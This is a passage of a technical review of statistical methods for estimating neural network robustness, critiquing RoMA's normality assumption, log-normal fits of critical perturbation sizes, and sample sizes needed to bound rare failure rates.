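with $Z$ standard normal and independent of $G$. A useful summary of its tails is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for every normal distribution. For the pool it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta^4]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]^2} = 3\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[G^4]}{\mathbb{E}[G^2]^2}.$$

The average of a quantity's square is never smaller than the square of the quantity's average. Applying this to $G^2$ shows that the kurtosis is at least 3, and that it equals 3 only if every photograph has the same gradient length. If the lengths vary, the kurtosis is above 3 and the pool is not normally distributed.

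If the gradient lengths are log-normal and their logarithms have standard deviation $\tau$, then $\mathbb{E}[G^4]/\mathbb{E}[G^2]^2 = e^{4\tau^2}$ and the kurtosis is $3e^{4\tau^2}$. For $\tau = 0.5$, the middle 95% of photographs have gradient lengths between 0.38 and 2.7 times the median, and the kurtosis is $3e \approx 8.2$. The kurtosis is 3.9 for $\tau = 0.25$ and 164 for $\tau = 1$.

To find the chance of a change above $k$ pooled standard deviations, average the normal tail over the photographs:

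$$P(\Delta > k\,\sigma_{\text{pool}}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(-k\,e^{\tau^2 - \tau U})\big],$$

where $U$ is a standard normal number that sets the photograph's gradient length. Numerical integration with $\tau = 0.5$ gives the following.

| Distance above the mean | Pool | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.0075 | 0.00135 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00086 | 0.00000029 |

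The pool's probability of exceeding five standard deviations is about 9 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the normal distribution's 3 in 10 million. The 4% of photographs with the steepest gradients produce nearly nine tenths of these extreme changes. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, but Novak and colleagues found that gradients in trained networks do vary between inputs when they took measurements near and away from training digits.

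A heavy-tailed pool is therefore not evidence against the single-input version. In this example, dividing each change by its own photograph's $sG$ would make the pool exactly normal. A normal-looking pool doesn't support the single-input version either. Noise can shift each photograph's output by a nearly fixed amount, for example when curvature is evenly spread. If these shifts happen to be normally distributed across photographs, the pool will be close to normal, whatever the distribution of the small variation around each photograph's shift.

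Pooling the output changes also leaves out each photograph's margin. A large change causes a failure only if it exceeds its photograph's margin, and photographs where the network is steep may have larger or smaller margins than those where it is flat. A failure rate calculated from pooled changes and an average margin could therefore be too high or too low.

### Random weights

The output also follows a mixture of normals with different widths when the weights are random. Given the values in the last hidden layer, the output is a sum of those values multiplied by independent normal weights, so it is exactly normal. Its variance is proportional to the average squared activation in that layer, which differs from one random network to the next. In a very wide network this average hardly varies, so the output approaches a normal distribution.

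Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, measure what remains at finite width. For a ReLU network with $n$ units per layer, the kurtosis of one unit in layer $\ell$ is

$$3\left(1 + \frac{5}{n}\right)^{\ell}.$$

With 100 units per layer, the kurtosis is 3.3 in layer 2, 3.6 in layer 4 and 4.4 in layer 8. With 1,000 units, it is 3.1 in layer 8. The 5 in the kurtosis formula also determines the spread of amplification in Hanin and Nica's theorem. Nica and Ortmann prove that the error of the normal approximation shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ at a fixed depth. A correction based on the fourth cumulant, which measures excess kurtosis, reduces the error to order $1/n^2$.

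*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) gives conditions under which a random network's outputs for a fixed set of inputs are nearly independent and nearly normal. The activation must be nonlinear and average zero for a standard normal input, which is true of tanh but not of the ReLU, and the width must usually grow exponentially with depth. In a deep enough network of this kind, even an image and a slightly perturbed copy get almost independent outputs. The gradient at the image is then a poor predictor of how far the output will move, although each output is almost exactly normal across random networks.

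## Tests of normality around a single input

For small noise around one input, theory predicts nearly normal logits in the middle of the distribution but guarantees little about the tail, which Levy and Katz's method, RoMA, relies on. According to Levy and Katz, earlier statistical methods assumed that the scores of perturbed images follow a normal distribution. RoMA first tests this assumption for each input and gives no estimate if the test fails.

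### How RoMA works

RoMA counts a changed answer as a failure only if the network gives the wrong class a probability above a threshold, which Levy and Katz set at 0.6. They reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when the network's confidence is low, so only confident errors go unnoticed. A failure occurs exactly when the runner-up score is above 0.6. For each input, the algorithm works as follows.

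1. Draw random perturbed copies of the input, usually 1,000, in which no value changes by more than a chosen limit $\epsilon$.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the runner-up score.
3. Apply the Anderson-Darling test to the scores.
4. If they fail, apply a Box-Cox transformation and test them again. If they fail again, stop without an estimate.
5. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores, find how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the mean (the z-score), and read the failure probability off a normal curve. If step 4 transformed the scores, transform the threshold in the same way.

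The Anderson-Darling test measures how far a sample departs from a fitted normal curve. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the $n$ samples that are at most $x$, and $F(x)$ the share that the curve predicts. The test statistic is

$$A^2 = n\int \frac{\big(F_n(x)-F(x)\big)^2}{F(x)\,\big(1-F(x)\big)}\,dF(x).$$

The denominator is small at both ends of the curve, so a gap there adds more to $A^2$ than an equal gap in the middle. A large $A^2$ is evidence against normality.

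The Box-Cox transformation replaces each score $x$ with

$$\frac{x^\lambda - 1}{\lambda}, \quad\text{or}\quad \ln x \ \text{ if } \lambda = 0.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the shape of the distribution stays the same, and values below 1 shorten a long right tail. Standard software picks the $\lambda$ that makes the sample look most normal.

### Two worked examples

In Levy and Katz's first example, $\epsilon$ is 0.04, which is about ten brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They made 10,000 perturbed copies of one photograph, and the runner-up scores passed the test without any transformation. The mean was 0.499 and the standard deviation 0.059, so the z-score is

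$$\frac{0.6 - 0.499}{0.059} = 1.71,$$

and the failure probability is 4.3%. The paper prints a z-score of 1.741, which gives 4.1%. Rounding in the mean and standard deviation can't quite explain the difference, since it could raise the z-score to 1.735 at most, but the difference hardly matters here.

The probability of a failure this common can be estimated by counting failures, without using a normal curve. About 400 of the 10,000 copies should have failed, so the count would give the probability to within about 0.4 percentage points.

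The photograph is also unusual, because a mean score of 0.499 implies that the noise changes the network's answer in about half of the draws. Softmax is almost linear around a probability of 0.5, so it barely skews the scores there.

The scores in the second example passed the test only after a transformation with $\lambda = 0.534$, which gave them a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092. Undoing the transformation gives a typical runner-up score of about 0.36 for this image. The printed z-score of 3.71 gives a failure probability of about one in 10,000, although the paper's robustness score of 99.98% would mean one in 5,000. At one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 contains about one failure, so this estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve at the edge of the data.

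### Results on photographs

Levy and Katz ran RoMA on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a VGG16 classifier. Before any transformation, only 1,282 of the images had normally distributed runner-up scores, so the single-input version of the normality hypothesis is wrong about raw scores for most of these images.

The scores pass the normality test much more often after the transformation. The algorithm produced an estimate in 82% of its runs when Levy and Katz tried many perturbation sizes, and in 90.48% when they kept $\epsilon$ at 0.04. The test was strict, accepting scores as normal only if it returned a value above 0.15. If this is a p-value, as is usual, the test rejects 15% of samples that really are normal. Rejected samples are tested again after the transformation, so even perfectly normal scores would pass only somewhat more than 85% of the time. For most images, then, some power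 of the runner-up score is close enough to normal that a test on 1,000 samples does not detect a difference.

The transformation failed more often for very small and very large perturbations. Levy and Katz guess that a very small perturbation gives every copy almost the same score, so the distribution is nearly uniform and no power transformation can make it normal. They suggest that a very large perturbation produces all labels about equally often, which would also make the scores nearly uniform.

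The guess about small perturbations fits poorly with theory, because shrinking the noise should usually make the scores more normal. A narrow distribution is also not necessarily flat. The cause may instead be numerical, since fitting a Box-Cox power becomes unstable when all the values are almost equal.

The failure of normality is easier to understand for large perturbations. If the network is confident both when it keeps its answer and when it changes it, the runner-up scores will cluster near 0 and near 1, and no single power transformation can turn those two separate peaks into one bell curve.

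The average failure probability at $\epsilon = 0.04$ ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. At these rates, a sample of 1,000 contains 6 to 29 failures on average. That is enough to compare the curve's estimates with a direct count, but Levy and Katz do not report this comparison.

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), a follow-up to RoMA, averages RoMA's scores over 100 images per category to estimate the robustness of the whole category. For DenseNet, another image classifier, the averages ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%. *gRoMA* reports a chance below 0.16% that any of these averages is wrong by more than five percentage points.

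That error bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires limits that the individual scores never cross. *gRoMA* sets these limits five standard deviations on either side of the mean, which is reasonable if the robustness scores are normally distributed across images. They probably aren't, because most are close to 100% and none can exceed it. Only the limits 0% and 100% are certain to hold, and with those the inequality allows a 61% chance of an error above five percentage points in one direction alone, which makes the bound almost uninformative. A five-point margin is also at least ten times larger than the estimated failure rates.

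### Sentences with changed words and letters

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) extended RoMA to text. They tested two versions of the language model BERT trained to label sentences as positive or negative, the one that performed best during training and the one from the end of training.

They perturbed each sentence by replacing randomly chosen words with words of similar meaning, which produced up to 1,000 variants. Of 1,821 sentences, 81.60% had normally distributed scores with the best version and 75.07% with the final one. The paper does not specify whether these figures were calculated before or after the Box-Cox transformation. This matters because the corresponding figures for photographs were 13% before the transformation and about 90% after it.

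By contrast, when Levy and colleagues simulated typing errors by replacing single letters in 500 sentences, with 500 variants of each, the scores were not normal even after the transformation. This is not surprising, because the central limit theorem requires many small effects, and a single wrong letter has only one effect, which may be large in an important word and negligible elsewhere.

Single-letter changes are few enough that Levy and colleagues tried all of them on all 1,821 sentences. The robustness estimates from the 500 sentences were very close to this exhaustive count.

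| Version of BERT | Estimate from 500 sentences | Exhaustive count |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 94.44% | 94.61% |
| Final | 93.94% | 93.84% |

Levy and Perl cite this as evidence that RoMA can be accurate even when the scores are not normal, though they accept that its formal guarantee then no longer applies. The evidence is weaker than it seems. In the word-substitution experiment, Levy and colleagues define robustness as the percentage of perturbed sentences on which the correct class keeps a probability above 0.5, which can be counted without a normal curve. If they calculated the typing-error scores this way, the close match shows only that the 500 sentences were typical of all 1,821. Even if they used the curve, failure rates of about 6% are too high to show much about how well it fits in the tail.

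The published version, *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2026), presents RoMA as a possible way to monitor language models while they are in use.

### Comparison with exact failure rates

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm called Exact Count that can calculate the exact failure rate of very small networks. It uses a verification program to check whether any input in a region causes a failure and whether any input avoids one. If both are true, it cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. Eventually every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the failure rate is the unsafe share of the total volume. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so the method soon becomes too slow.

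Levy and colleagues wrote their own version of Exact Count and compared it with RoMA on the benchmark networks from Marzari and colleagues. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six networks, which had random weights, two or five inputs, and two hidden layers of 32 units.

| Network | Inputs | Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2_20 | 2 | 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 2_56 | 2 | 55.44% | 54.44% |
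| 2_68 | 2 | 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 5_09 | 5 | 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 5_50 | 5 | 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 5_95 | 5 | 95.35% | 95.41% |

RoMA was never wrong by more than one percentage point, and it took about eight minutes per network. Exact Count took between four minutes and an hour and was faster than RoMA on two of the six networks.

This agreement does not test RoMA on rare failures, because the lowest failure rate in the table is over 10%. Counting failures among 10,000 random inputs would estimate any of these rates with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. An error of one point would also matter much more for a rare failure, since an estimate of 1% would be 10,000 times too high if the true rate were one in a million.

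The shape of the tail matters little at such high failure rates. On a normal curve, a failure rate of 10.6% puts the threshold about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. The heavier-tailed Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled as before, gives a rate of 8.4% at the same threshold, about a fifth less.

The benchmark also differs from RoMA's usual task, which involves small perturbations of one input. Each input in the benchmark ranged over the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the comparison used random inputs from the entire space.

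Exact Count could not finish on the other six networks. One was a random network with ten inputs, and five came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. RoMA estimated that the ACAS Xu networks broke one of their safety rules on 0.82% to 2.79% of inputs. For each of these networks, Marzari and colleagues had calculated a range that contains the true rate with at least 99% confidence, and each of RoMA's estimates falls inside the corresponding range.

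This is the closest the comparison comes to rare failures, but the ranges are wide. For the network with a RoMA estimate of 0.82%, the range is 0.45% to 5.01%, so an estimate could be several times too high or too low and still fall within it.

### Noise in the weights

Some of the clearest reports of normal outputs come from experiments that add noise to the weights and leave the input unchanged. *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators* (Yan, Juan and colleagues, 2021) studies chips that store each weight in an imprecise physical device, so the weights on the chip differ slightly from the trained ones.

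Yan and colleagues trained the digit classifier LeNet, chose one test image and added independent normal noise to every weight 10,000 times. The changes in each of the ten outputs closely followed a normal curve. They found the same pattern in other networks, including a 110-layer ResNet, and concluded that it holds for any independent normal noise of equal size on the weights.

In their explanation, each unit in the first layer adds up fixed inputs multiplied by noisy weights, and this sum is exactly normal. Later layers add up many noisy terms, so by the central limit theorem their results should stay close to normal.

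The argument applies only partly to noisy inputs. In a fully connected first layer, every unit has its own weights, so weight noise affects each unit independently. Input noise affects all the units at once, so their values vary together, which weakens the averaging in the next layer. The result therefore makes the single-input version more plausible but does not test it.

The fit also gives little evidence about the tail. Yan and colleagues judged it by the average differences between the histogram and the normal curve over 100 bins, and 10,000 normal draws usually include none more than four standard deviations above the mean.

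### What a passed test shows about the tail

Passing the Anderson-Darling test means only that a finite sample does not look clearly different from a normal one. Levy and Katz argue that the test prevents RoMA from treating a non-normal distribution as normal, which would make its estimates sound, but no test of a finite sample can guarantee this.

The largest of 1,000 normal values typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A failure probability of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the mean, and the Anderson–Darling test has no data between these two points. The test's extra weight on the tail does not help there, because the whole region beyond the largest value typically contributes about 0.0005 to $A^2$, which must reach almost 0.6 for a sample to fail at the 15% level.

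Suppose that an image's scores are normal and that the threshold lies six standard deviations above the mean, but that one noise draw in 10,000 makes the network behave differently and pushes the score just past the threshold. About 90% of samples of 1,000 draws contain no such draw. These samples are normal, so they pass the normality test as often as any other normal sample, and RoMA estimates a failure probability of about one in a billion, which is 100,000 times lower than the true probability.

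Most of the remaining samples contain exactly one failure. A single score at six standard deviations raises $A^2$ by only about 0.1, so the sample will usually still pass. RoMA then calculates the probability of failure from the mean and standard deviation alone, so it estimates about two failures in a billion even though one of its own 1,000 draws failed. Comparing the number of failures in the sample with the number the curve predicts would expose the error, but the algorithm doesn't do this.

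The estimate can also be too high. Suppose again that a two-class network's logit difference is exactly normal with mean −4 and standard deviation 1, so that the answer changes in 3 draws out of 100,000. The transformation $\ln(p/(1-p))$ would turn the rival's probability $p$ back into this normal distribution, but Box-Cox includes only powers and the plain logarithm. The best power, about 0.03, brings the scores so close to normal that a test on 1,000 draws would rarely detect the difference. Yet the fitted curve gives a probability of 17 in 100,000, more than five times the true value.

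With a larger sample, a normality test can detect smaller departures from normality. Levy and Katz suggest increasing the sample size when the algorithm fails to return an estimate. This can help if the distribution is normal and the first sample failed the test by chance, but if the distribution is not normal, a larger sample makes another failure more likely.

### Leaving out inputs that fail

RoMA gives no estimate for an input whose scores fail both tests, so its averages leave those inputs out. In the experiment with $\epsilon = 0.04$, they made up 9.52% of the photographs. For the rest, the failure probability averaged 1.64% across the ten categories. The average over all 10,000 photographs could be between about 1.5% and 11%, depending on the failure probabilities of the missing ones.

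The network may well fail more often on the missing photographs than on the rest. If noise often changes the network's answer for a photograph, the runner-up scores can form two peaks, near 0 and near 1, and the photograph is then likely to fail the normality test. If the missing photographs had an average failure probability of 20%, the overall average would be 3.4%, about twice the reported level. A normal curve is unnecessary for photographs like these, since 1,000 draws would contain about 200 failures, which could be counted directly.

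Levy and Perl propose two options when the test fails. One is to evaluate every possible perturbation, as Levy and colleagues did for typing errors, but this is rarely feasible. The other is to narrow or change the set of perturbations until the scores become normal, for example by replacing typing errors with word substitutions.

Changing the perturbations also changes what the failure rate measures. A low failure rate under word substitution is no evidence that a model can handle typing errors, which users will make whether or not the scores are normally distributed. Levy and Perl do require the certificate to flag the perturbations it leaves out, and they accept that high-risk uses may need full coverage.

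Trying several sets of perturbations also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If the scores are not normal under any of five sets, but each set independently has a 30% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 83%.

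## How sensitivity differs from one input to another

RoMA's estimates imply that noise makes a classifier fail almost five times as often on cats as on trucks. Individual images also differ in sensitivity, and one way to compare them is by their critical perturbation size, the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. In the L2 norm, this size is roughly the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient if the network is nearly linear around the input.

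Each input has one critical size but a distribution of output changes under random noise. The critical size also depends on the margin, which does not affect output changes. The distributions of critical sizes and output changes over the same dataset can therefore have different shapes. Critical sizes are never negative, so their distribution cannot be exactly normal, even in a linear network, where normal noise produces exactly normal output changes.

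If a network is nearly linear around an input with L2 critical size $r$, and normal noise has standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate, the answer changes when the margin falls at least $r/s$ standard deviations below its mean. When the noise is small, most failures occur on inputs at the low end of the critical-size distribution.

### Robustness curves

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) plots, for every perturbation size $\varepsilon$, the share of inputs on which a perturbation of at most that size can cause an error. If the network classifies all the unperturbed inputs correctly, this curve is the cumulative distribution of their critical sizes.

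Which of two networks is more robust can depend on the size of the perturbation. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Bosman, Berger and colleagues compare two digit classifiers. The first network's answer withstood every perturbation of up to 0.012 per pixel on all images, and the second's did on 93% of them. At 0.04, the shares fell to 49% for the first and 66% for the second. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that for any two sets of perturbation sizes that do not overlap, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust throughout the first set and the other throughout the second.

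An attack gives only an upper bound on the critical size, since a smaller harmful perturbation may exist. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds robustness curves from these upper bounds. A verifier gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation up to some size changes the answer. A complete verifier can close the gap between the two bounds given enough time.

### Log-normal or normal?

Bosman and colleagues studied 12 fully connected MNIST networks that verification researchers often use. For each network, they used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out any it misclassified. They searched for each remaining image's L-infinity critical size in steps of 0.002 with a complete verifier called BaB, allowing an hour per query. The average critical size on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 across the networks, or about 7 to 17 brightness levels.

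The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest vertical gap between a sample's cumulative distribution and a theoretical one. It did not reject a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks.

Liu, Chen and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020). They trained 34 small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and estimated the critical sizes of 100 correctly classified images for each. They tested each network's estimates for normality with the D'Agostino-Pearson test, which checks skewness and kurtosis, and reported that 25 networks passed and 9 failed. They count a p-value above 0.05 as a pass, but their printed p-values give 22 passes and 12 failures at that cut-off. The reported counts match a cut-off of 0.01. If all 34 distributions were normal, about two should fail at the 0.05 cut-off.

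The two results conflict less than they seem to, because 100 images are too few to distinguish reliably between a normal and a log-normal distribution. In one of Bosman and colleagues' networks, the critical sizes had a mean of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.035. The cumulative curves of a normal and a log-normal distribution with these values differ by at most 0.092. With 100 images, the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects a curve only if the gap between it and the data exceeds about 0.14, so a roughly normal sample would often pass as log-normal. That cut-off also assumes that the curve was chosen in advance, and the correct cut-off for a curve fitted to the same images would be about 0.09.

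When Bosman and colleagues repeated the test on 400 other training images for five of the networks, the standard cut-off fell to about 0.07 and the log-normal fit no longer passed. They blame the test, which they consider too strict for large samples and for values on a grid. The grid can shift the cumulative curve by about 0.03 for the network above and 0.06 for the least robust one. But a larger sample is supposed to reveal smaller departures, and the rejections would also be expected if the log-normal shape were only roughly right.

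But a weak test cannot be the whole explanation. The D'Agostino-Pearson test would usually reject a log-normal sample as spread out as the one above, so many of Liu and colleagues' samples must have been less skewed. They also measured a lower bound on the critical size, which may be well below the true value because their verifier was incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a true claim. On one small network, where they could also compute nearly exact values, the non-zero bounds were between 44% and 100% of those values. The nearly exact values also failed the normality test. The verifier may have affected the shape of the other distributions as much as the networks did.

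Liu and colleagues wanted to use normality to detect attacks. Their system accepted an input if its estimated critical size was large, or if adding the input to a window of recent inputs did not make the window look much less normal. When valid and adversarial inputs arrived in random order, every adversarial input that the system accepted was accepted because of the normality check.

### What 100 images leave out

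A kind of input that makes up 1% of the data is missing from 37% of samples of 100. Even when such an input is present, the test may not detect it. In the network with a mean of 0.071, at least one of the 97 training images had a recorded critical size of only 0.001, which means the search had found or allowed for a harmful perturbation at 0.003. Under a log-normal distribution with the sample's mean and standard deviation, the chance of a value below 0.003 is about 3 in 100 billion. Under a normal distribution it is 2.6%, but most of that probability falls on negative sizes, which are impossible.

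A log-normal curve fitted to the logarithms would be wider, so this image would be less surprising. The recorded value could also be too low if the verifier ran out of time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test could not have shown whether the image is a real outlier, because one image in 97 moves the cumulative distribution by only 0.01.

### Other networks and adversarial training

Bosman and colleagues also tested convolutional networks, adversarially trained networks, and networks for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images. They used a faster verifier, α,β-CROWN, for most of these. The table lists the counts of their results on test images.

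| Networks | Log-normal accepted | Log-normal rejected | Test not valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 fully connected MNIST networks, ordinary training | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 other networks, ordinary training | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 adversarially trained networks | 8 | 9 | 3 |

The test was invalid when some images had a lower bound of zero, because a log-normal variable is always positive. Bosman and colleagues conclude that most adversarially trained networks do not follow a log-normal distribution. This holds for test images if the invalid cases count as failures, but on training images 10 of the 17 valid cases passed. The second row also suggests that adversarial training is not the only cause of the failures, since the log-normal fit did no better on the other ordinary networks.

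The verifier often ran out of time on the larger networks. On the traffic-sign networks, between 25% and 100% of images had unresolved queries close to the critical size, so the shape of those distributions is uncertain. Bosman and colleagues also trained two MNIST architectures in three ways each. These networks give the best comparison because the average gap between their bounds was at most 0.003. Both ordinary versions passed the test, and all four adversarially trained versions failed it on test images. In one architecture, adversarial training raised the average critical size from 0.031 to 0.174 or 0.268, depending on the method. Such training typically protects images only up to a chosen perturbation size, here 0.2 or 0.3. Critical sizes may therefore cluster around that limit, which would not fit a distribution with a long right tail.

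### Estimating a low quantile

An average critical size doesn't show how sensitive the most fragile inputs are. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose reporting a low quantile instead, usually the 5th percentile. They call this quantile the robustness margin, which is unrelated to the margin between logits.

One way to calculate a confidence interval for the 5% quantile of critical sizes assumes that the sizes are log-normal and uses the mean and standard deviation of their logarithms. Another sorts the observed sizes and uses the binomial distribution to choose two of them as the ends of the interval, without assuming any shape for the distribution. The researchers tried both on three of the MNIST networks, drawing samples of 10 to 850 from critical sizes calculated in advance. To tell reliably which of two networks had the larger 5% quantile, the log-normal method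 needed about 100 images and the sorting method needed at least 200.

The method that assumes no distribution shape needs a minimum number of images. The values for all $n$ sampled images lie above the true 5% quantile with probability $0.95^n$. The smallest observed value is a safe lower end for a 95% interval only once this probability drops below 2.5%, which takes 72 images. Meeting the same requirement for the 0.1% quantile takes about 3,700 images.

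The log-normal method can produce an interval for the 0.1% quantile from 100 images, but only by extrapolating the curve beyond the data. Kielhöfer and colleagues checked the method at the 5% quantile, where its intervals overlapped the value from 850 images in all three networks. The sizes in one of these networks had failed the log-normal test, so the method seems to tolerate some error in the distribution's shape at that level. However, overlap is a lenient criterion, and the check does not cover rarer inputs.

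### Small margins and the power law

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) gives an older argument that predicts the shape of the low end of the distribution of critical sizes. It approximates the critical size as the margin divided by the rate at which an attack reduces it, then replaces this rate with its average $k$ over the dataset. Under this approximation, the share of inputs that an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can change is the share with a margin below $k\varepsilon$.

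Next they treat the logits as independent random numbers drawn from the same distribution. Nothing then keeps the top two apart, and the density of the gap between them is positive at zero. For small gaps, the chance of a gap below $\delta$ is therefore proportional to $\delta$, which gives

$$P(\text{critical size} \le \varepsilon) \approx C\,k\,\varepsilon$$

for some constant $C$. Halving the perturbation should halve the number of errors it causes.

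The prediction matched experiments well, although real logits are not independent. Cubuk and colleagues measured how the error rate grew with perturbation size $\varepsilon$ in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and fitted a power law $A\varepsilon^B$. The exponent $B$ was between 0.9 and 1.3 for the fast gradient sign method and related attacks. It was 1.2 even for a network that had memorised randomly shuffled digit labels. The exponent was between 1.8 and 2.5 for an attack that pushes the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, rather than the class with the second highest.

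On ImageNet, the error rate followed the power law for attacks smaller than 0.2 brightness levels, which already caused errors on up to a quarter of images. The error rate levelled off for larger attacks.

This is hard to reconcile with a log-normal distribution at the low end. For the MNIST network with a mean of 0.071, the matching log-normal curve puts 0.65% of images below 0.02 but only 0.004% below 0.01, a drop by a factor of about 180. With an exponent of 1, the share would halve. Both descriptions could fit the bulk of 100 images equally well and still give very different shares of extremely fragile inputs. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) reports a third pattern, in a single-layer MNIST classifier. The density of critical sizes looked roughly linear near zero, which would make the share of fragile inputs grow as the square of the perturbation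 size.

Cubuk and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist because networks have many small margins, and not because the data have many dimensions. Their formula supports the claim about margins better than the claim about dimensions. Margins explain the exponent, but the number of errors at a given $\varepsilon$ also depends on $k$, which is large when a large gradient is spread over many input dimensions. They also trained a network to be more confident, which left it with fewer small margins but the same exponents. It was more robust to attacks that used its own gradients, but not significantly more robust to attacks made on another network.

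### Dataset error under random noise

Critical sizes describe the worst perturbation for each input. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, instead use random noise and measure the error over a whole dataset. They add normal noise to every numerical input, scaled to that input's usual variation, and calculate the average squared error of the predictions. For classifiers they use the Brier score, the corresponding measure for probabilities. They repeat this many times and report the level that the error stays below in 95% of the repetitions. They take this level directly from the simulated errors, so they don't need to assume that the errors are normally distributed.

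They then divide the quantile by the error without noise, and plot the result as the noise increases. The plots fit a Gompertz curve very closely,

$$f(\sigma) = d + (a-d)\,e^{-e^{-b(\sigma - c)}},$$

which starts slowly, rises most steeply at $\sigma = c$ and levels off at $a$. Here $\sigma$ is the noise level as a fraction of each input's own standard deviation. The curve explained at least 99.3% of the variation in every case. A flexible curve with four parameters should fit most smooth rising data well, so this is weak evidence that the Gompertz shape is special. In the network that predicts cancer deaths, the steepest point is at 0.97 and the experiment stopped at 1. The fitted curve had covered less than 40% of its rise by then, so its final level is an extrapolation.

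Levene and Harris also rank the five datasets by an index that removes the curves' height and compares only their shape.

| Dataset | Noise level at which the error doubles | Robustness index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | Above 1 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The index ranks the cancer-deaths network as the most robust, although its error doubles at a lower noise level than any other network's. The height of these curves matters for any practical use.

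The 95% quantile also describes the average error over a dataset, not the error on one input. With 1,000 MNIST images and separate noise for each, the noise draws that cause large errors mostly average out, so the quantile lies close to the mean. A few very fragile images would hardly change the quantile.

### Differences between training runs

Fragility depends on both the input and the network. Bosman and colleagues ranked images by critical size on several MNIST networks, and the rankings from any two networks had an average correlation of 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images.

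Even networks trained the same way can differ in how many images they can be proven robust on. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. They then checked 100 test images per network with the verifier α,β-CROWN. Across the ten networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while the share of images that the verifier could prove safe against changes of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks trained to detect frost in images of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

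Part of this may come from differences in how easy the networks are to verify. Le and Cao gave the verifier five minutes per image, and an image without a proof lowers the network's share whether or not a harmful perturbation exists. The average share fell from 81.6% at a perturbation size of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. Typical critical sizes in Bosman and colleagues' MNIST networks were several times larger, so many of the missing proofs were probably time-outs.

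In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used adversarial attacks to measure distances to the boundary, so verification time did not affect the measurements. They report consistent results across random seeds, most explicitly for the boundary's curvature. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or accuracy did.

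The MNIST differences seem to come from the networks rather than from the choice of test images. When Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, the networks' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher. For the Mars networks, the correlation was as low as 0.31 at one perturbation size, so picking the best seed on one set of images may not help much on another.

Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers that report better certified robustness, including Hu and colleagues' work on billion-parameter networks. None gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points, less than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. The comparison is not quite fair to Hu and colleagues, because their certificates come from a built-in Lipschitz limit and need no search that can time out. Their results could vary much less between seeds, but confirming this would require repeated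 training runs.

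## Estimating the probability of a rare failure from samples

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to run the network on random inputs and calculate the fraction that fail. This method requires no assumption about the shape of any distribution, but it takes a very large number of inputs when failures are rare.

### The cost of counting

If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. When $p$ is one in a billion, this chance falls to 1% at

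$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{10^{-9}} \approx 4.6 \text{ billion}.$$

If 4.6 billion draws produce no failures, we can say with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a billion. A single failure would rule out that conclusion, and even a network with a failure probability of one in ten billion would have a 37% chance of failing at least once during the test.

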